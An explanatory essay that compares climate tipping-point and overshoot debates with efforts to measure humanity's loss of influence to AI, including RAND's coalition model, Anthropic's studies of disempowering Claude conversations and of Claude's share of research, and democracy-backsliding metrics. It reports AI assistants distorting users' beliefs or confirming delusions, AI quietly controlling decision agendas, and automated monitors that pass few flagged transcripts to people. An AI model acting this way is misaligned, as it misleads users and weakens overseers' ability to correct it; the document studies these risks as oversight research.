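In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) think researchers should use the term much less. Two decades earlier, their co-author Oppenheimer had helped propose defining danger in terms of the ice sheet and the ocean circulation.

Critics of the term "tipping point" object that it now covers too much. Researchers have applied it to ocean currents, social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste, which have little in common. Even in physics, it can suggest a precision that does not exist. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards, between 1.4°C and 8°C of warming. In some climate models, the circulation sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions. If the real ocean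 behaves like this, there is no exact threshold for better measurements to find.

Kopp and colleagues also doubt that the term "tipping point" makes people act. Governments tend to change policy after a crisis that everyone recognises, such as a flood, but people may not notice a tipping point even as they pass it. In 2017, many participants in climate negotiations confused tipping points with the temperature limits that governments had negotiated. Someone who expects sudden disaster at 1.5°C may give up once the world passes it, or stop trusting scientists if nothing dramatic follows.

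Armstrong McKay and colleagues had already dealt with part of the first objection by defining a tipping point as a change that keeps itself going, even if it is neither abrupt nor irreversible. They exclude changes that don't sustain themselves, such as the loss of summer sea ice. This definition helps researchers, but it probably won't stop the public from picturing a tipping point as a cliff. Pep Canadell of the Global Carbon Project, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), sets the controversy aside because the damage is growing every year whatever people call it.

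The claim about despair has the weakest support. Kopp and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis for others to test. They cite a survey in which the British public doubted society's response to tipping points more than its response to climate change in general. But they also cite an experiment in which people read either a gradual or a tipping-point account of climate change, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was.

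The two sides mostly agree on policy. Armstrong McKay and colleagues present the danger as a probability that grows with warming, and Kopp and colleagues conclude that every fraction of a degree matters. A government could cut emissions for either reason. The disagreement matters more for a government considering a drastic step, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, to keep warming just below a particular limit. That might make sense if damage were known to rise sharply at that limit, but not if the limit were chosen as a compromise.

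### Passing a threshold and coming back

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues used simple models to show that a system can pass a real threshold for a while and still recover if the pressure on it falls soon enough (*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, 2021).

In one model of the Atlantic circulation, where the threshold is 4°C of warming, a larger overshoot does less lasting harm than a smaller one because it is shorter. In one run, warming peaks 1°C above the threshold and takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, and the circulation collapses to less than a quarter of its strength and stays there. In another, warming peaks 2°C above the threshold but settles at 1.5°C within 1,150 years, and the circulation weakens sharply and then recovers.

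For an overshoot that rises and falls symmetrically, the system avoids tipping if

D ÷ G < 16 × (τ ÷ T)²

Here D is how far warming peaks above the threshold, G is the gap between the threshold and the level at which warming settles, and T is the time spent above the threshold. The system's timescale, τ, is how long it takes to recover from a small disturbance at 1.5°C of warming. If the time above the threshold doubles, the largest safe overshoot falls to a quarter.

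Suppose that two systems each have a threshold of 2°C and that warming later settles at 1.5°C. One has a timescale of 50 years and the other 5 years.

| Peak above the threshold | Longest safe time above it, slow system | Longest safe time above it, fast system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25°C | 283 years | 28 years |
| 0.5°C | 200 years | 20 years |
| 1°C | 141 years | 14 years |

In the models, slow systems such as ice sheets and ocean circulation can survive for centuries above their thresholds, while fast ones such as the Amazon rainforest and the Indian monsoon can survive for only decades or years. A slow system's point of no return therefore lies beyond its threshold, and how far beyond depends partly on how fast people can bring the temperature down.

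Ritchie and colleagues chose the thresholds from earlier estimates and modelled each system alone, so they did not test whether one collapse could set off another. They also concede that existing technology may not be able to cool the planet as fast as some of their safe paths require. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Peter Cox, one of the researchers, takes the result to mean that slowing and reversing warming is always worthwhile. Another scientist, Lade, fears that people will misread it as permission to wait a century.

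The result suggests that a society can cross a danger threshold and still recover. If the invented country had set a limit of 40% on AI's share of important decisions, it would have passed the limit in year 15 and could still have started to rebuild as late as year 22. But the recovery in Ritchie and colleagues' models depends on somebody reducing the pressure. Governments can still cut emissions on a warmer planet, while residents who lose influence to AI also lose the means of regaining it.

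### What happened at 1.5°C

The world's average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level. This did not yet break the 1.5°C limit in the usual sense, because the limit refers to long-term warming and a single year can be unusually hot. The IPCC dates the crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period with average warming above 1.5°C.

Averaging temperatures over 20 years prevents false alarms but delays confirmation that a threshold has been crossed. If the underlying temperature rises steadily by 0.25°C per decade, the 20-year period centred on the 1.5°C crossing ends ten years later, when warming has reached 1.75°C. Forecasts can fill in the missing decade, but the verdict then depends on them. In October 2025, McField and colleagues expected long-term warming to reach 1.5°C within ten years.

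Under the same rule, officials in the invented country would get the warning too late. They have to act by year 17, but a 20-year average centred on that year would not be complete until year 27, five years after the last chance to start rebuilding. The share also rises smoothly, so averaging would delay the warning without making it any more reliable.

It is hard to tell whether the temperature limits led to action. Knutti and colleagues thought the limits had been ineffective up to 2015, when the world was heading for 3–5°C of warming by 2100. By 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the expected warming under current policies at about 2.6°C. Some of that improvement may be due to the limits, but solar and wind power also became much cheaper, and no one can observe what would have happened without the limits. David Victor told National Geographic in 2014 that the 2°C target was a mixture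 of "fantasy and irrelevance", because he thought it was unrealistic and poorly connected to the damage people were doing.

The evidence for fatalism is thin, as the experiment on tipping points suggests, but redefinition is easier to document. Knutti and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that nobody had settled whether a temperature target was a ceiling or a level to which warming should eventually return. Climate Analytics (2016) found that most of the available low-emission scenarios already exceeded 1.5°C temporarily before 2100. So the looser reading, which allows warming to pass the limit and later fall back, was available from the start. Physics gives this reading some support, because some systems can survive an overshoot, but it also lets each government leave the cooling to its successors.

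Reefs are among the systems that do badly under this reading. McField and colleagues think reefs will survive at a meaningful scale only if warming settles below 1.2°C, with as little overshoot as possible. Interference with the climate has therefore become dangerous by one of O'Neill and Oppenheimer's 2002 definitions, the one based on reefs, while long-term warming is still within the agreed limit.

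### What carries over to human influence

Climate policy had advantages that a limit on the loss of human influence would lack. Knutti and colleagues think a good target variable should relate clearly to what people want to achieve, have a reliable historical record, respond to human actions in ways scientists understand, and be easy to explain. Global temperature meets most of these requirements. AI's share of important decisions is easy to explain, but nobody has a long record of it or a tested model of what drives it. It can also miss the decisions that matter most, such as the invented country's handover in year 30.

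Even the baseline for measuring global warming is open to dispute. The IPCC has used "pre-industrial" to mean 1750, but thermometer records of global temperature begin only around 1850. Moving the baseline to 1850–1900 makes scientific sense, but it also changes how much of the past emissions each country is held responsible for, so governments have a stake in the choice.

A baseline for human influence would matter just as much. Suppose the invented country forbids AI's share from rising more than 40 percentage points above its starting level. If officials measure from year 0, when the share is 10%, it reaches the limit in year 20, which leaves two years to start rebuilding. If they measure from year 5, when the share is already 20%, it reaches the limit in year 25, when it is too late to start rebuilding. Real countries that want a baseline would have to start measuring soon, before AI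 makes many more of their decisions.

Some lessons from climate policy apply even without good models. The 2°C limit is a convention, like the famine thresholds, and a legislature could set a limit on AI's share of decisions the same way. It should publish the evidence separately from the judgement about what people are willing to lose, so that nobody later mistakes a compromise for a safe level. It should also decide in advance on the baseline, the averaging period and how to treat temporary breaches, because each becomes harder to settle once somebody stands to gain from a particular answer.

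A legislature can also begin before it settles on a final number. Knutti and colleagues argue that limiting warming to 1.5°C or to 2°C requires very similar decisions now, so governments should agree on the first steps before they agree on a final limit. In the invented country, training new people to check the systems would be a sensible first step whether the limit was 40% or 50%. But the limit would need a wider safety margin than a temperature limit does, because residents who found in year 31 that they had set it too high could no longer lower it.

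## What measurements of human influence show so far

If a legislature set a limit on the loss of human influence, someone would need to measure how close the country was to that limit. So far, most of the direct evidence about AI's effect on people's influence comes from one company, Anthropic.

### The indicators that researchers have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Four of them show how much work remains.

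| Indicator | Data so far | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Standard accounts divide income between labour and capital, with no category for AI | People and AI often produce things together |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Anthropic's figures for its own research | Someone has to define "major" and "mainly" |
| Share of widely consumed content that AI mainly makes | Estimates for a few kinds of content, such as computer code | Authors may not disclose that they used AI |
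| Complexity of legislation | The texts are public, so anyone can measure them | Laws also grow more complex for other reasons |

None of these indicators has a threshold, a question Kulveit and colleagues leave open. They also ask how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. AI's share of a hospital's work would rise if a doctor let AI write up her notes, which might give her more time to decide on treatment. It would also rise if she signed whatever diagnosis AI suggested, which would leave her with less say than before.

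The figures for code have the same problem. A study in the journal Science found that AI now writes about 29% of Python functions (short blocks of code) in the United States and a lower share elsewhere (reported in Fortune, 2026). But a programmer who tells AI what to build and tests the result still decides what the program does.

Labour's share of GDP has the longest record, but it would probably fall too late to give a warning. Suppose a firm with an income of 100 pays 60 to its staff. If AI starts making half of the staff's decisions but they stay on to sign the paperwork, labour's share is still 60%. It falls only when the firm dismisses them. Even then, a fall wouldn't necessarily show that humans had lost influence, because the money might go to human shareholders who still had full control of the firm.

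### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the policy research organisation RAND, propose a more formal measure in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of human influence. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing with each other. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The researchers propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

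A hypothetical hospital board has five members who decide by majority vote. Any three members are just enough to win a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The hospital replaces the board members with AI systems one at a time.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
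| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three people can still settle anything by agreeing. With three AI members, the people can settle nothing without an AI system's vote, and the AI systems can settle everything without the people. Anyone who knows the voting rules can find this threshold before any harm occurs. The first column gives an earlier warning, since it has already fallen from 10 to 1 when there are two AI members.

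Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose influence by being replaced, by AI receiving votes, or by AI controlling the agenda. Agenda control would not change this table. If an AI system read 200 proposals and passed three of them to five human board members, all ten coalitions would still consist of people. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three because people would not know about the options they never saw. To detect it, the board would have to examine a sample of the 197 rejected proposals.

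The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Three generals ruling a country together would fit that description, so an analyst would also have to check whether the coalition consisted of people or AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and critical infrastructure, and testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making if they had to. Those tests come closest to measuring a point of no return. RAND is still developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making.

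### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

One paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In the paper's example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment, against their own values. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates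 their position.

A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the conversations, after a smaller model had removed those that were clearly irrelevant. For beliefs, a mild case might be a failure to correct a minor error, and a severe one might be confirming a delusion. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

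| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

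Sometimes users revealed that harm had probably occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, they had apparently adopted false beliefs or acted on them. In another 0.018%, they had acted in ways that did not fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never mention it in the chat.

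The severe rates depend on how the classifier separated severe cases from moderate ones. More than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but it could still have confused the two. If 5% of the conversations rated moderate for beliefs were really severe, the severe rate for beliefs would rise by about a quarter. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates. They studied only Claude, and looked at single conversations without following users over time.

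To look for a trend, researchers used more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Some of the rise could reflect a change in who was giving feedback. As Claude improved, fewer people may have had ordinary failures to complain about, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample. A shift towards personal subjects can't explain all of the rise, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects.

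Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor way to detect this harm, like the survey in year 34 of the invented country.

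Developers also use such ratings to train preference models, which score an AI system's answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that was trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not greatly increase or reduce the share that were disempowering.

The study is good evidence that AI can distort some people's judgement, but it measures a different loss from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. In year 34, residents of the invented country could be equally clear-headed, so a survey of their conversations might find nothing wrong even if they had no power to change the rules.

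Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, even if what they produce with AI reflects their values less well. Economically and culturally important work could then drift away from what people value, even while people still do some of it. To test this, researchers would have to compare what these people produce with AI to what they say they want, which a study of separate conversations cannot do.

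### How much Anthropic delegates to Claude

Anthropic also publishes figures on how much of its work AI does. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure is the share of lines merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude. The share depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had doubted an earlier claim of 90%.

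In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

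At that pace, a regulator who checked once a year could miss most of the change. But the 26% is the share of work that has crossed the line between AL3 and AL4, so a modest change in how people did their tasks could move many of them across it within a few months and look abrupt. Publishing the share at each level every month would make the pace easier to judge.

Anthropic built the index, which it calls a prototype, from its own internal records, such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier risk report from the company and concluded that a staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and question framing. Good data about other companies would make these weaknesses matter less, but CSET's *When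 AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', and these evaluators could check how it classifies its tasks.

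Even accurate figures would not show who is in control. Anthropic says that people still choose the goals, and that Claude is much weaker at this than at carrying out the work. One test used 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. The best Claude model proposed a better next step than the researcher in 51% of them in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been good, Claude models did better only about 20% of the time. This is only tentative evidence that people's judgement is still needed, because another copy of Claude judged the answers.

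Boudreaux recommends tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. Anthropic's data on overrides show that its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier, even on the hardest tasks. Anthropic presents this as evidence that Claude's code works, but overrides would also become rarer if staff checked the code less carefully. Anthropic could test for this by planting known errors in a sample of Claude's work. If reviewers caught 90% of them one year and 60% the next, the fall in overrides would be a warning that human oversight was weakening.

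People may also delegate more even when the AI has not changed. In the longest sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, uninterrupted work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

Much of the supervision is automated too. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions. Raj reports that another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Fifty may be enough if the system ranks the transcripts well. But a person would have to read some of the other 99,950 to find out how many serious cases are among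 them. The hospital board would face the same problem with its rejected proposals.

### How political scientists measure decline without a coup

Political scientists have spent years trying to measure a similar loss. An elected government can fill the courts with its supporters, pressure newspapers and make it harder for opponents to campaign. Elections still take place, and there may be no single step that ends democracy.

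The research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) tries to detect such changes by asking experts on each country to rate many features of its politics for every year. The experts judge, for example, whether elections were free and fair and whether the government censored the press. A statistical model combines their ratings and adjusts for some experts being stricter than others. If a government weakens several institutions slightly, the ratings can fall together even without a coup. V-Dem's 2026 report points to sharp declines across Western Europe, according to a commentary in The Korea Times.

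Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, questioned whether the global decline in democracy was real. They looked at indicators that depend less on experts' judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They considered that the difference from expert ratings might arise because the experts are biased, or because leaders are using subtler tactics that the objective indicators miss.

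The first explanation is plausible because experts read the news. Suppose that experts in every country lower their ratings by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, because they keep hearing that democracy is in trouble. The world average then falls by 0.02 although democracy itself hasn't changed, and reports of the fall give the experts more reason for pessimism the next year. Consulting more experts doesn't remove the bias if they all share it.

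Helmke and Rau, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for signs of this bias in 19 rounds of surveys about American democracy and found none. Among other things, they examined experts who had rated countries for V-Dem and experts who spoke out about democracy on Twitter. They acknowledge that they could not test the theory directly, and their data cover only one country. Other defenders of V-Dem also found no systematic pessimism among its experts. They add that objective indicators contain hidden judgements. To count the journalists a government has jailed, for example, someone has to decide who is a journalist and why each was arrested.

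Another response is to combine the two kinds of evidence by using observable facts to predict the scores that experts would give, as Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues do in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. This reduces the influence of any one expert's mood, but the method learns from expert scores, so it could reproduce a bias the experts share. It could also miss a new tactic that leaves no trace in the observable facts.

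In a later reply, Little and Meng say they aimed to start a debate about measurement, not to settle how democracy has changed. Their finding is hard to interpret because election results would look much the same whether democracy were healthy or governments had learned to weaken it while keeping the appearance of competition. The evidence that experts are biased is also weak. It is therefore reasonable to take the expert ratings seriously without relying on the exact size of the decline they show.

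Anyone measuring AI's effect on human influence would face a harder version of this dispute. In the invented country, an indicator based on election results would show a healthy democracy even in year 34. Experts could see that elections no longer changed who made the decisions, but critics would suspect them of repeating widespread warnings about AI. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Democratic Erosion Consortium, 2025) recommends weighing the strengths and weaknesses of each type of measure, since subjective measures are more open to bias and objective ones can miss what is hard to count.

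Researchers could check for bias by having the experts rate the same description of a fictional country every year, mixed in with the real ones. If ratings of the fictional country fell, the experts would have become gloomier or stricter. If only the ratings of real countries fell, bias would be a less likely explanation.

### What would count as a warning

People who disagree about what makes a decline catastrophic should also look for different warnings.

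| What makes it a catastrophe | A possible warning | Whether anyone could measure it now |
|---|---|---|
| A deadly event | Near misses and smaller incidents | Yes, and some laws already require reports |
| Passing the point of no return | Restoring human decisions takes longer each year | Only if organisations run trials |
| Losing the ability to correct errors | Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Yes, in any organisation willing to test them |
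| Permanent lock-in | AI systems gain control over their own rules | Often, by reading the rules and checking who applies them |
| Collapse after accumulated damage | Services recover more slowly from small failures | Partly, but with many false alarms |
| A fall in how well people live | Worse health or lower incomes | Yes, from ordinary statistics |

Most existing measures would give a late warning. In the invented country, deaths from the supply failure would appear in the statistics six years after residents lost the power to change the rules. Tests with planted errors could have revealed a problem while the country still had people able to check the systems. Those tests would sometimes have raised false alarms, perhaps because a few tired reviewers did poorly that month.

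Officials can justify a small precaution on weaker evidence than a drastic one, and so possibly years earlier. If a measure means giving up C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C ÷ L. Suppose the loss is 100. Training a few extra people to check the systems means giving up 1, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, or above 2% if the training has only a 50% chance of working. Halting automation means giving up 30, perhaps because hospitals would miss cancers that AI could have found, so it is worthwhile only above 30%.

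When officials act at a probability of 5%, about 19 in 20 alarms will be false, even if their estimates are accurate. They should tell the public this before the first alarm, or people may stop listening after a few false ones. If residents of the invented country had started a training programme in year 10 and not needed it, they could have cancelled it the next year. An alarm in year 23 would have been correct, but it would have come too late for them to finish the programme.
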